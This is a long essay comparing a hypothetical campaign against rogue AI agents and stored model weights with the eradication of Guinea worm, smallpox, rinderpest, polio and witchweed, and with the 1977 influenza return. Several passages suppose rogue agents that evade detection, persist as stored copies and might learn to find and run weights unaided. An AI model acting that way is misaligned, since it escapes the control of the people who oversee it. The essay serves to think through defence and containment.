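Operators can effectively stop running agents by disconnecting a machine, closing a cloud account or repairing the flaw through which an agent broke in. Eradication may still be possible without anything like a vaccine, since the Guinea worm campaign has got this far by blocking the routes of infection. But nobody has tried such measures on an established population of rogue agents, even in one limited area, as Dowdle's criteria would require. The measures also have no effect on weights stored on an unplugged disk, which, like the forest monkeys, are beyond the campaign's reach. A public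 model library is more like a village dog with a known owner, because its staff can delete a file within minutes, though not the copies that people have already downloaded.

Rogue agents are harder to detect than Guinea worm. The worm is easy to recognise once it emerges, yet national programmes investigated more than a million reports in 2025 to find those 10 people and 684 animals. A rogue agent has no such obvious sign, and much of its activity looks like ordinary machine-learning work. A privately stored copy is like a dog whose worm has not yet emerged, except that the worm will appear in about a year and the copy may never come to light. Public libraries list their files openly, but investigators learn almost nothing from finding a popular model there. Dowdle's criterion requires a test that identifies infections able to spread, and inspecting an unmodified model file cannot show whether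 someone will later run it as a rogue agent.

Political and financial support for eradication is hard to maintain, even when nobody wants to keep the parasite. The World Health Assembly first called for the elimination of Guinea worm in 1986, and forty years later the programme still needs donors and safe access to villages. Fighting in Mali kept health workers out of about a quarter of the affected places in 2025. CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress* reported that WHO estimates funding for neglected tropical diseases is about 30 per cent lower than before COVID-19. The director of the Guinea worm programme told the Associated Press (2026) that American aid cuts had forced changes in logistics but had not stopped the work in the villages.

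A campaign against rogue AI would also face resistance if it tried to destroy model files, because companies and researchers want to keep them. Dog owners in Chad want to keep their dogs too, and the Guinea worm programme can work with them because it asks them to tie up their dogs, not give them up. A campaign that targeted running agents and left ordinary model files alone would probably get far more cooperation, but it would leave most of the possible sources of new agents in place.

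### Why a stored file is not an infected dog

The comparison is weakest on Dowdle's remaining criterion, that the pathogen has no reservoir outside humans and does not multiply in the environment. Stored weights resemble an animal reservoir in that they persist after the active cases have stopped, but a file on a disk does not copy itself or start running. An infection in animals multiplies and spreads to people without anyone's help. If a dog with a Guinea worm wades into a pond, for example, there may be several infected dogs and an infected child a year later.

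The number of model files does grow as people upload them to public libraries, download copies and release new models. This is a kind of growth in the environment, but it depends on people's decisions. The copies do no harm until someone builds an agent from one and loses control of it, so millions of them could exist for decades without producing a rogue agent.

Stored files are also worse than infected animals because they can last without spreading. An animal reservoir lasts only as long as the infection keeps passing to new hosts, and it dies out if each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case. Suppose that each infected animal led, on average, to half a new infection a year later. Starting from 684 infected animals, there would be 342 after one year, 171 after two and fewer than one after ten, even if health workers never found every infected dog. A file that searchers miss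 lasts as long as the disk does, or longer if someone copies it to a new one.

WHO's waiting periods depend on the worm's life cycle. WHO certifies a country only after three full years without an infection, and it will monitor the whole world for three more years after the last country qualifies. The worm matures in at most about fourteen months, so three years without an infection cover at least two generations. No comparable waiting period exists for a stored model, because a copy can still run after three years of inactivity.

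The danger from stored files can be estimated by multiplying the number of copies by the chance that someone restarts a given copy as a rogue agent. If there were a million copies, each with a one in ten million chance of being restarted in a year, there would be about one restart a decade. Deleting nine-tenths of the copies would reduce that to about one a century, if the remaining copies were no likelier to be restarted than the deleted ones. These figures are invented, and the real chance per copy is unknown. It could rise sharply if rogue agents learned to find stored weights and run them without help, because the files would then be a source of new cases, much as infected dogs are for Guinea worm.

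## Smallpox, rinderpest and the 1977 influenza: viruses left in freezers

A virus in a laboratory freezer is more like a dormant copy of a rogue AI than an infected dog is. It does not multiply or spread, and it causes new cases only if someone takes it out or lets it escape. Laboratories still hold the viruses that cause smallpox and rinderpest, the only two viral diseases that people have eradicated. An influenza strain that disappeared in 1957 came back in 1977, very probably from a laboratory's stock.

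### Smallpox after the last natural case

The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to WHO's *Immunization, Vaccines and Biologicals*. The following year the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, who worked one floor above a laboratory that grew it. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had most likely reached her through the air in a poorly maintained service duct. Expert witnesses disputed this at the university's trial for breaking safety law, which ended in acquittal. Nobody has established how Parker caught the virus. In 1966 an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox had also begun with a photographer at the same medical school.

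Once there were no natural cases of smallpox left, laboratories were the most likely source of new ones. A 1979 international agreement required them to destroy their smallpox strains or send them to two designated repositories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Today the repositories are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk.

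Their collections are fairly small. In its report on a November 2021 meeting, WHO (2022) counted 120 strains at VECTOR and 360 isolates, or separate samples of the virus, at CDC. CDC had used up about 70 more in research. One of its long-term freezers broke down in April 2021, and staff kept the samples in another freezer until August.

WHO's member states meant these collections to be temporary. In 1996, according to WHO, they decided to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but they put it off, and the stocks still exist 27 years after that first deadline. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised a "further, temporary" retention because the research would not be finished that year. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* lists the next review for 2029 or sooner.

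Supporters of keeping the virus want to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits against it in case smallpox returns. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) adds that this research has helped against mpox, a related disease that is still spreading. Destroying the stocks would rule out another accident like Birmingham's at either site. The research has also achieved much of its purpose, and WHO's own committee said in 2021 that, with a second drug approved, the programme was meeting its objectives. But if someone had kept a secret stock, destroying the official ones would not remove the threat, and scientists could no longer test new treatments against the live virus.

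WHO inspects both repositories, usually every two or three years. The United States, which has one of them, left WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). WHO's inspectors still visited the Atlanta repository from 27 April to 1 May, and WHO (2026) reported no problems that needed immediate correction.

### The vials in the cold room

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, before his laboratory moved. He found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him, containing 327 sealed glass vials with labels dated from 1946 to 1964. Six vials were labelled "variola", the smallpox virus, or "alastrim", its milder form.

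CDC (2014) investigated the find with the FBI. The six vials dated from 1947, 1954 and 1959. All six contained genetic material from the virus, and the virus was still viable in at least two. The newest vial was 55 years old, and the vials had been kept in a refrigerated room at about 4°C rather than in a freezer.

Investigators never learned who had made the vials. The building dates from 1968, so someone must have brought them from elsewhere. Several laboratories shared the room, which had no inventory and no record of who entered. As far as the staff knew, nobody had ever locked it. The numbering on the boxes skipped two letters, so at least two more boxes may once have existed.

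FDA (2016) acknowledged that it had not fully inventoried its laboratories in 1980, when countries were supposed to be gathering their smallpox stocks in one place, or in 2003, when the United States introduced a new control programme for dangerous pathogens. One scientist had used the room since 1992 without knowing what was in the boxes, although the labels were typed and easy to read. CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

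The official account of where the smallpox virus was had therefore been wrong for 34 years, in a country that ran one of the two repositories. Smallpox was still eradicated in the Dahlem sense, because nobody had caught it from the vials and no health service had to resume vaccinating the public. But the absence of cases since 1978 cannot show whether other vials exist.

### The influenza that came back

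H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957, when another type replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in northeastern China, in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to WHO, so people called it the Russian flu. It spread around the world but was mild. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) puts the death rate at about five per 100,000 people, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. It mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, who had had little or no chance to become immune before 1957. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, or 76 per cent, fell ill in nine days.

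Influenza viruses mutate as they multiply, so if the 1977 virus had been spreading unnoticed for twenty years, it should have looked quite different from its ancestors. Rozo and Gronvall compared one of its surface proteins with the same protein in strains from 1947 to 1957. The closest matches came from Albany in 1948 and 1950, Rome in 1949 and an army base in Missouri in 1951. The paper gives the match as 98.4 per cent but also as four differences among 566 amino acids, which would be 99.3 per cent. On either figure the protein had hardly changed in more than 25 years, and *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) describes the virus as missing decades of evolution.

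A frozen virus does not multiply, so it does not mutate. The researchers who first noticed the match also considered natural explanations, such as the virus surviving in ice or in an animal in which influenza changes very slowly. Rozo and Gronvall think these are unlikely, given what is known about how influenza evolves. There is therefore strong evidence that someone had stored the virus, but much weaker evidence about how it got out.

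A laboratory escape is the simplest explanation for the 1977 influenza. Many samples of the virus could not multiply at higher temperatures, a trait that usually appears only after repeated handling in a laboratory. At the time, WHO asked Soviet and Chinese influenza laboratories about a possible escape. They replied that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time, and WHO ruled out an accident. Their replies are poor evidence, because NIH could have said much the same about smallpox in good faith in 2013, a year before forgotten vials of the virus were found on its campus.

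A better objection, from Rozo and Gronvall, is that almost identical viruses appeared in three parts of northeastern China at nearly the same time, which a single escape does not easily explain. A single escape might explain it if the virus had already been spreading for a while, and *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* dates the release to about a year before anyone detected the virus.

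Rozo and Gronvall favour the explanation that the 1977 virus came from a vaccine trial that went wrong. In 1976 another H1N1 virus, a swine influenza, infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, which revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. Soviet researchers had already tested live, weakened influenza vaccines on almost 40,000 children, and a plant in Odessa was mass-producing a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Researchers may have taken an old strain out of storage to make a vaccine, or to infect volunteers and see whether a vaccine protected them. If they had not weakened the strain enough, it could have spread from the people who received it.

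The most specific evidence for this comes from C. M. Chu, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, who told the American virologist Peter Palese that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Such trials would explain the virus's mildness, its sensitivity to heat and its sudden appearance in several places. But this testimony is second-hand, and Rozo and Gronvall cite no record of the trials. They consider a third explanation, deliberate release as a weapon, unlikely but not impossible.

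The argument matters to virologists because opponents of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more harmful, cite 1977 as an example of what a laboratory accident can do. Furmanski (2015), in *The 1977 H1N1 influenza virus reemergence demonstrated gain-of-function hazards*, argued that the virus escaped unintentionally from a microbiology laboratory, and that it mattered little which one. Rozo and Gronvall agreed in their reply that the strain came from a laboratory, but maintained that giving an insufficiently weakened virus to thousands of soldiers is quite different from a single escape.

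Later papers still disagree. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release during laboratory activities as established, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody has confirmed any of the theories about frozen samples. A vaccine trial fits more of the facts, but without records from the time, this explanation is only plausible.

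The two main explanations have much the same implications for dormant copies. In both, people with an ordinary professional reason to handle an old virus accidentally put it back into circulation, and nobody could then recall it. Its descendants were still infecting people almost thirty years later.

A similar mistake nearly happened with H2N2, another type of influenza, which had stopped circulating in 1968. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received the virus by accident in kits meant to test their skills. The CDC and WHO had to tell them all to destroy the samples.

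### Rinderpest: record the sequence, then destroy the stock

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed 80 to 90 per cent of the animals in herds with no immunity. The last confirmed outbreak was in 2001, and in 2011 the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared the world free of the disease. The eradication plan banned vaccination, so today's cattle have no protection. An escape from a laboratory is probably the most likely way for the disease to return.

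The two organisations wanted to confine the virus to a few inspected laboratories, and first had to find out who had it. Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues (2013), in *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, surveyed 150 countries and found stocks in 44 laboratories across 35 countries. *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* gives 55 laboratories for a 2011 survey and 22 for 2016, of which only five had official approval. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, report that the number of known holders had fallen to 14 by 2022. Depending on the starting figure, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the holders had given up their stocks in about eleven years.

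Some scientists were reluctant to destroy samples they might need for research. In 2015 the organisations began a programme called "sequence and destroy", in which laboratories record the virus's full genetic sequence before destroying the sample. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* presents this as an incentive, because scientists keep the data and give up only the dangerous material. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* describes how the Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had studied rinderpest since the 1960s, sequenced its archived strains in this way.

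Some holders want to keep some of their samples. Japan had kept a weakened rinderpest strain so that it could make vaccine in an emergency, according to *Complete Genome Sequence of Japanese Vaccine Strain LA-AKO of Rinderpest Virus* (Takamatsu, Terui and Kokuho, 2015).

A recorded sequence is also a kind of reservoir, because it survives when the stock of virus is destroyed, and scientists have already rebuilt an extinct relative of the smallpox virus from sequence data. *Transboundary Animal Diseases* calls it ironic that the advances that made laboratories more willing to destroy their samples may also have made it easier for the virus to return.

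Replacing a stored virus with its genetic sequence still reduces the risk. A dropped vial can cause an outbreak, whereas skilled people with a well-equipped laboratory would have to decide to recreate the virus from its sequence. The virus is not fully extinct while the sequence exists, but a laboratory that has destroyed its samples can no longer release them by accident.

### When the stock is a file

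Nobody could "sequence and destroy" a model's weights, because recording the numbers before deleting the file would create another copy. A laboratory could keep its test results and a checksum, which investigators could use to recognise the model later but not to rebuild it. Those records would be enough for a historian, but a researcher would need the weights to run new experiments on the model.

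The number of holders is also very different. Two institutions officially hold smallpox and 14 were known to hold rinderpest in 2022, and inspectors can visit them all. Nobody knows how many holders a popular open-weight model has. A rogue agent that runs on stolen or altered weights is more like the viruses if investigators find it before many people have copied it, because they might then have only a few holders to deal with.

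Viruses are much harder to copy than files. A laboratory has to grow them in living cells, under strict safety rules for smallpox, and experiments can use up a sample, as happened with the 70 or so isolates at CDC. Anyone can copy a file perfectly, and the original is unchanged. The WHO officials who watched CDC destroy the vials knew those vials were gone, but someone who watches a company delete a file can't tell whether backups remain.

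Companies can forget what they have stored, as NIH did, but a file is easier to find than a vial if its owner cooperates. After the discovery in 2014, NIH told all its laboratories to search their freezers, refrigerators and cupboards by the end of September. Searching a company's connected disks for a known model's checksum would take far less work, because a program could do it. The program would miss encrypted files and anything on a disconnected drive, where a forgotten copy is quite likely to be.

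Storage does not reliably destroy viruses or AI model files. Some of the freeze-dried smallpox virus survived for at least 55 years without maintenance. An ordinary portable drive might well fail sooner, but copying a file to a new drive loses nothing, while regrowing a virus to replenish a stock risks introducing mutations.

Researchers concluded that the 1977 virus had been in storage because it lacked the mutations it would have gained by circulating. Running a model does not normally change its weights, so a copy restarted after ten years in storage would have the same weights as one that had been running all along. If a rogue agent reappeared after everyone believed it gone, investigators would need server records or the agent's own notes to tell whether they had missed a running machine or someone had restarted a stored copy. If they had missed a machine, they would have to search networks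 again for other running copies. If someone had restarted a stored copy, they would need to find out where it came from and who else had one.

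## Polio: when the vaccine and the laboratory restart the disease

The smallpox vaccine could not bring smallpox back, because it contained a different virus. The oral polio vaccine has almost ended polio, but it contains live, weakened poliovirus, which occasionally regains the ability to paralyse children. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO, UNICEF, Rotary and others founded in 1988, therefore has to stop using the oral vaccine, its main tool, before it can finish eradicating polio. It withdrew one part of the vaccine in 2016, and large outbreaks followed. Vaccine factories have also released poliovirus by accident.

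### How a live vaccine can cause polio

Poliovirus comes in three types, all of which multiply in the gut, spread mainly through faeces and occasionally invade the nervous system. Most infected people never know they have the virus. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, put the risk of paralysis at about one in 200 infections for type 1 and one in 2,000 for type 2.

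Albert Sabin developed the oral vaccine in the 1950s. Its weakened strains multiply in a child's gut and produce immunity there. According to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, this immunity prevents children from shedding poliovirus in their stools if they are later exposed to it. The injected vaccine, which contains killed virus, protects a child from paralysis but does not stop an infected child from shedding the virus. Another advantage of the oral vaccine is that the weakened virus can spread to other children and immunise some of them.

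The same spread makes the vaccine dangerous. Viruses make copying errors as they multiply, and after a few weeks in one child the vaccine virus can lose the mutations that keep it weak. Before 2016 the vaccine paralysed around 200 to 400 people a year in this way, most of them isolated cases. The altered virus soon runs out of people to infect where nearly everyone is immune, but it can pass between children for months or years where many have missed their vaccinations. By then it spreads and paralyses as readily as wild polio, and specialists call it a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

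Laboratories can estimate how long such a strain has been spreading by counting its mutations. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* explains that one stretch of the genome gains about ten changes a year, and that a type 2 virus counts as vaccine-derived once it has six. A strain found in the Philippines in June 2019 had 64 and had probably been spreading unnoticed since 2014. Researchers reasoned the same way about the 1977 influenza virus, whose lack of mutations suggested that it had been stored in a freezer.

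People with certain inherited immune deficiencies are another source of vaccine-derived virus. They cannot clear the vaccine virus and may shed it for years. One British man shed it for about 28 years. The virus usually doesn't spread to other people, but GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) describes a type 1 strain in Algeria that paralysed someone in January 2025 and was also found in sewage. It was genetically linked to a patient with an immune deficiency, making it the first documented circulating strain of presumed immune-deficient origin.

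Doctors can do little for these patients, because the only available antiviral drug, pocapavir, is experimental and available only on compassionate grounds. Finding the patients is also slow. Since January 2024, India has screened 340 people with immune deficiencies and found four who had carried vaccine-derived virus, none of whom was still shedding it.

### The withdrawal of the type 2 vaccine

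By 2015 the type 2 part of the oral polio vaccine seemed to be doing more harm than good. Nobody had found a case of wild type 2 polio since 1999, and in 2015 an international commission certified that the wild virus was eradicated. But the vaccine children swallowed still contained a weakened type 2 virus. According to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent* (2015), type 2 strains had caused more than 97 per cent of the 686 paralytic cases from circulating vaccine-derived viruses since 2006.

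In two weeks of April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one that contained only types 1 and 3, a change specialists call "the switch". Countries were also supposed to give every child at least one dose of the injected vaccine, which covers all three types, and GPEI kept a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine for outbreaks. Planners expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that.

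The first two years were promising because the virus was in only four countries. It then spread to many more, as figures from Molodecky and Sutter show.

| Period | Paralytic cases from circulating vaccine-derived type 2 | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to April 2019 | 84 | 7 |
| May 2019 to April 2020 | 544 | 21 |
| May 2020 to April 2021 | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| May 2021 to April 2022 | 758 | 20 |
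| May 2022 to April 2023 | 601 | 20 |

GPEI had commissioned Molodecky and Sutter to find out what had gone wrong, and they called the switch a failure. In eight years, these strains had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. At one case per 2,000 infections, 3,300 cases imply at least 6.6 million infections. Roland Sutter had earlier called the switch a success in *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*, which he wrote while working in WHO's polio department.

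The evaluators describe a tenfold increase from the 318 such cases recorded worldwide between January 2010 and April 2016. That period was shorter than the eight years after the switch, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold. The switch also prevented some cases. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 per cent of the isolated vaccine-caused cases to type 2, which would be at most about 1,200 over eight years. Outbreaks at the old rate would have added about 400. Even if the switch prevented all of these cases, about twice as many followed it. The old rate might have risen even without the switch, because countries were running fewer mass vaccination campaigns.

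### Why the outbreaks continued

Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame slow, small and poorly run responses. In the fourth year, 42 per cent of detections came from places that the latest vaccination campaigns in the same country had not covered. For 44 per cent of detections, the next campaign came more than three months after GPEI's headquarters learned of the virus. Pakistan and Syria had stopped their first outbreaks quickly with large campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had not, and the virus spread from those two countries to their neighbours.

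GPEI also went ahead after securing only about half of the injected vaccine it needed. It had first planned a stockpile of 750 million doses of type 2 oral vaccine but settled for 519 million. Manufacturers had stopped producing more because strict rules now applied to anyone who handled the type 2 virus, so GPEI could not replenish the stockpile quickly or easily return to the old vaccine.

The outbreak vaccine contained the same live type 2 strain that had caused the problem, so each campaign risked starting a new outbreak where it missed too many children. Of the 26 vaccine-derived type 2 strains found in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after the switch, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. All 14 strains found in Nigeria also originated in Nigeria. One of these, from July 2020, paralysed more than 760 people in 15 countries.

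Some of the preparations for the switch also caused outbreaks. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that several African countries ran extra campaigns with the old vaccine because modellers had warned of falling immunity to type 2. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held two in March and April 2016, after almost a year without any. About a year later, health workers detected strains descended from the vaccine used in that last round.

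Leftover vials were a smaller problem. Countries were supposed to destroy all of the old vaccine, but most checked fewer than 30 per cent of their local clinics. *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* (Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson, 2016) had modelled what might happen if somebody used a leftover dose. A leftover dose may have started the 2019 outbreak in Pakistan, which had rid itself of type 2 in 2017. That outbreak lasted two years, spread to Afghanistan and caused more than 500 cases across the two countries. The evaluators could link hardly any other outbreaks to old stock.

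GPEI had also never defined what would count as failure. Cases rose more than sixfold between the third and fourth years, but no formal evaluation followed until August 2023. Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to check progress every three months after the next withdrawal and judge the result at the end of the second year.

Egypt fared much better. More than 95 per cent of its children receive their routine vaccinations, including the injected polio vaccine. Inspectors still repeatedly found vaccine-derived type 2 virus in sewage across the country between 2020 and 2022, but it paralysed nobody. High coverage gave the authorities about two years to get rid of the virus before it harmed any child.

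### A more stable vaccine

Since March 2021 GPEI has used a redesigned type 2 oral vaccine called nOPV2. Its designers altered the virus's genome to make it harder for the virus to lose the changes that weaken it. *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)* reports that most of 231 virus samples collected in Uganda in the year after health workers used the vaccine there still had the designers' alterations.

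The virus in one sewage sample, however, had lost all the key changes. It had exchanged parts of its genome, on both sides of the section that encodes its shell, with related gut viruses, and it was about as harmful to nerve tissue as wild type 2 poliovirus. It did not spread widely, probably because most children in the area had been vaccinated. *Emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus strains from the novel oral polio vaccine* describes similar exchanges in the Central African Republic, which happened soon after vaccination and perhaps inside a vaccinated child.

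By May 2024, nOPV2 had given rise to at least 15 new strains in ten countries, and these strains had paralysed 94 people. There were 1,359 type 2 cases in the two years from May 2021, so most of those must have had other origins. Molodecky and Sutter think the new vaccine also did some indirect harm, because countries postponed urgent campaigns while they waited for it.

Type 2 outbreaks have since become smaller. GPEI counted 448 cases in 2024 and 161 by mid-November 2025. In Africa, where nOPV2 has been the main outbreak vaccine, detections had fallen by a third in 2026, according to *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026). Better campaigns may have contributed as much as the vaccine. Researchers have also begun testing redesigned vaccines against types 1 and 3. *Safety and immunogenicity of novel live attenuated type 1 and type 3* reports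 on a first trial in American adults.

### Laboratories and vaccine factories

Stopping the oral vaccine would still leave poliovirus in laboratories and factories. The injected vaccine cannot revert, but manufacturers make it by growing large quantities of live virus and then killing it, and the live virus could leak from their factories. Other institutions keep the virus for research and diagnosis.

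WHO sets the rules in its Global Action Plan for Poliovirus Containment. The third edition, GAPIII, was in force at the time of the switch, and the fourth, GAPIV, came out in 2022. WHO wants countries to reduce the number of facilities that keep the virus "to the absolute minimum". GPEI's *Key points and Frequently asked questions on containment* (2025) presents this as a lesson from smallpox. Governments designate the facilities they consider essential, and each must then pass audits to earn a full certificate.

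In 2018, 30 countries had 102 designated poliovirus facilities. GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) lists 70 in 20 countries on 3 August 2026, including 22 in the United States, ten in France and seven each in China and Russia. Only ten of the 70 had full certificates, although all were supposed to have them by the end of 2026. South Africa destroyed its stock, which left Africa without a designated facility.

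These counts leave out undeclared stocks. In late 2025 GPEI named Germany, Switzerland and five other places in the European region that kept poliovirus outside designated facilities. Researchers may also have unknowingly frozen poliovirus in old stool samples they collected for other purposes.

Vaccine plants have leaked poliovirus several times. In September 2014 a GlaxoSmithKline plant in Rixensart, Belgium, released 45 litres of concentrated live poliovirus into the sewers, and it passed through a treatment works into a river. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. In April 2017 a spill at a plant in Bilthoven, the Netherlands, exposed two workers to wild type 2 virus. One of them became infected despite being fully vaccinated, and stayed isolated at home until the worker stopped shedding virus about four weeks later.

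In late 2022 Dutch authorities found wild type 3 virus in sewage near the same site and traced it to an infected employee. The international commission had certified wild type 2 as eradicated in 2015 and wild type 3 in 2019, so both Dutch workers carried viruses that no longer existed in nature. Neither is known to have infected anyone else. The Netherlands had high vaccination rates and tested its sewage, but a virus that leaked in a poorly vaccinated city might have spread.

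Containment rules can also hinder eradication. Molodecky and Sutter want WHO to relax them until type 2 has stopped circulating, so that manufacturers can make enough vaccine and laboratories can test samples quickly.

### Wild polio in 2026

Wild type 1 poliovirus still spreads continuously in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and travellers sometimes carry it to countries that had been free of it. In 2010 a virus from India paralysed more than 450 people in Tajikistan, eight years after WHO's European region, which includes Tajikistan, was certified polio-free. Africa was certified free of wild poliovirus in 2020. Within two years, a virus from Pakistan had caused one case in Malawi and eight in Mozambique. GPEI declared that outbreak over in 2024. In 2025 German laboratories found wild type 1 virus in sewage.

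Afghanistan had 42 polio cases by 23 October 2026, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Herriman's *Polio* (2026) put the number at 50 in early November. Pakistan had 11 cases by the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026), compared with about 30 in 2025. Afghan authorities attribute their outbreak to refugees returning from Pakistan, while the virus in three of the Pakistani children was related to strains from Afghanistan. Vaccinators in Afghanistan had to stop going from house to house in October 2024, and they reach fewer young children when families have to come to them.

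In November 2025 the certification commission considered it highly unlikely that wild polio would stop spreading by the end of 2026. Even if it did, the commission could not certify eradication before 2029. GPEI hopes to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine in 2031 if wild type 1 is gone and the vaccine-derived outbreaks are under control. A failed withdrawal would do more harm than the one in 2016, because type 1 paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does.

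### Open-weight models as a live vaccine

New open-weight models resemble the oral vaccine in some ways. People distribute both because they are useful, but both can cause the problem that a campaign is trying to end. Most doses and most downloads do no harm, but a few bad outcomes may be enough to undo years of work.

Polio also shows how a campaign can eradicate one lineage without ending the harm. Wild type 2 poliovirus has been certified as eradicated since 2015, yet type 2 polio has paralysed thousands of children since then. At its 2025 meeting, the certification commission acknowledged that vaccine-derived viruses had in effect replaced wild ones in Africa. A campaign against a single rogue AI lineage could have the same result.

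Withdrawing the type 2 vaccine before outbreaks were under control was dangerous because it left each new group of babies without gut immunity. Halting open-weight releases, by contrast, would not remove any protection that people already have. Defenders could keep the models they had downloaded, though they would miss out on better ones, and some would have to pay for closed models instead. The failure of the 2016 withdrawal is therefore a weak argument against a halt, but a better one for agreeing in advance on what would count as failure and for learning to stop outbreaks before relying on prevention.

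Molodecky and Sutter suggest that low-risk regions should stop using the remaining oral vaccine first, so that other regions can learn from them. This approach would work poorly for AI models, because if Europe stopped publishing open weights, Europeans could still download a model the day it was released in China.

Vaccine strains and models also become dangerous in different ways. A vaccine virus reverts through random mutation, in one child at a time. Copying a model's weights does not change them. A model would more likely go rogue because training had given it a harmful tendency, or because people had retrained it, given it dangerous instructions or lost control of it. A fault from training would be present in every copy at release. A developer has some chance of finding such a fault beforehand, but cannot test for everything that other people might later do with the weights.

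The comparison is weakest on the benefits. A child who swallows the vaccine usually becomes immune and may pass immunity on to others. Downloading an open model protects people only if someone uses it for defence. If that leads to a repaired program, everyone who installs the repair benefits, whether or not they have the model. Most downloads are for other purposes, such as writing or programming, and add to the number of stored copies without making rogue agents easier to stop.

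Vaccine virus is also easier to get rid of than published weights. When a well-vaccinated country stops using the oral vaccine, the weakened virus normally disappears from its population within months, though some remains in laboratories, leftover vials and a few long-term carriers. Health workers could collect most of the old vaccine in 2016 because only a few manufacturers made it and it came in vials that needed refrigeration.

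## Witchweed and buried seed: outlasting a dormant population

Witchweed is a parasitic plant that attacks corn and sorghum. Its seeds can survive in the soil for up to 15 years after the last plant has died, whereas the weakened poliovirus soon dies out where most children are immune. The United States has been fighting witchweed since 1957 and had cleared 99 per cent of the infested land by 2003, but it still has not finished, largely because live seeds remain in the ground.

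### Seventy years in the Carolinas

In 1955 a graduate student from India noticed witchweed (*Striga asiatica*) near the border between North and South Carolina. He recognised it because it was ruining sorghum in his own country, according to the Weed Science Society of America's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (2010). Nobody knows how it got there. In 1957 Congress paid for an eradication campaign, which the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) now runs with the two states. *Overview and status of the witchweed (Striga asiatica) eradication program* reports that more than 432,000 acres (about 175,000 hectares) have been found infested since then.

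A single witchweed plant can produce 50,000 seeds as fine as dust. Each seed holds so little food that the seedling dies unless it attaches to the root of a suitable grass within a few days. The seeds stay dormant until they sense strigolactones, chemicals that roots release into the soil and that also attract helpful fungi.

The campaign began with scouts searching on foot and on horseback, and the authorities paid bounties for sightings and penalised people who failed to report the weed. Farmers may not grow corn or other host grasses on quarantined land. APHIS's *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020) lists the goods that need treatment before they leave a quarantined area, including soil, hay, root crops and used farm machinery. Workers wash or steam-clean these goods, or fumigate what they cannot clean.

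Plant Health Australia's *Eradication of red witchweed on track* puts the cost of eradication in the United States at more than $260 million over 64 years. That is about $4 million a year, or a total of $600 for every acre ever infested. The money may still be well spent, because APHIS estimates that witchweed could cut corn yields by up to 10 per cent if it spread through the Corn Belt, and a tenth of the 2023 American corn crop was worth about $7 billion.

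Eradication has seemed close for more than two decades. APHIS once aimed to release every infested site from quarantine by the end of 2001. In a factsheet headed "Eradication Within Reach", APHIS (2003) reported that 99 per cent of the infested land was clear. In 2010 Alan Tasker, the programme's manager, said the programme was "99 percent of the way there". *Optimizing Pest Management*, APHIS's annual report for 2025, still gives the reduction as more than 99 per cent, from 440,226 regulated acres to 2,530.

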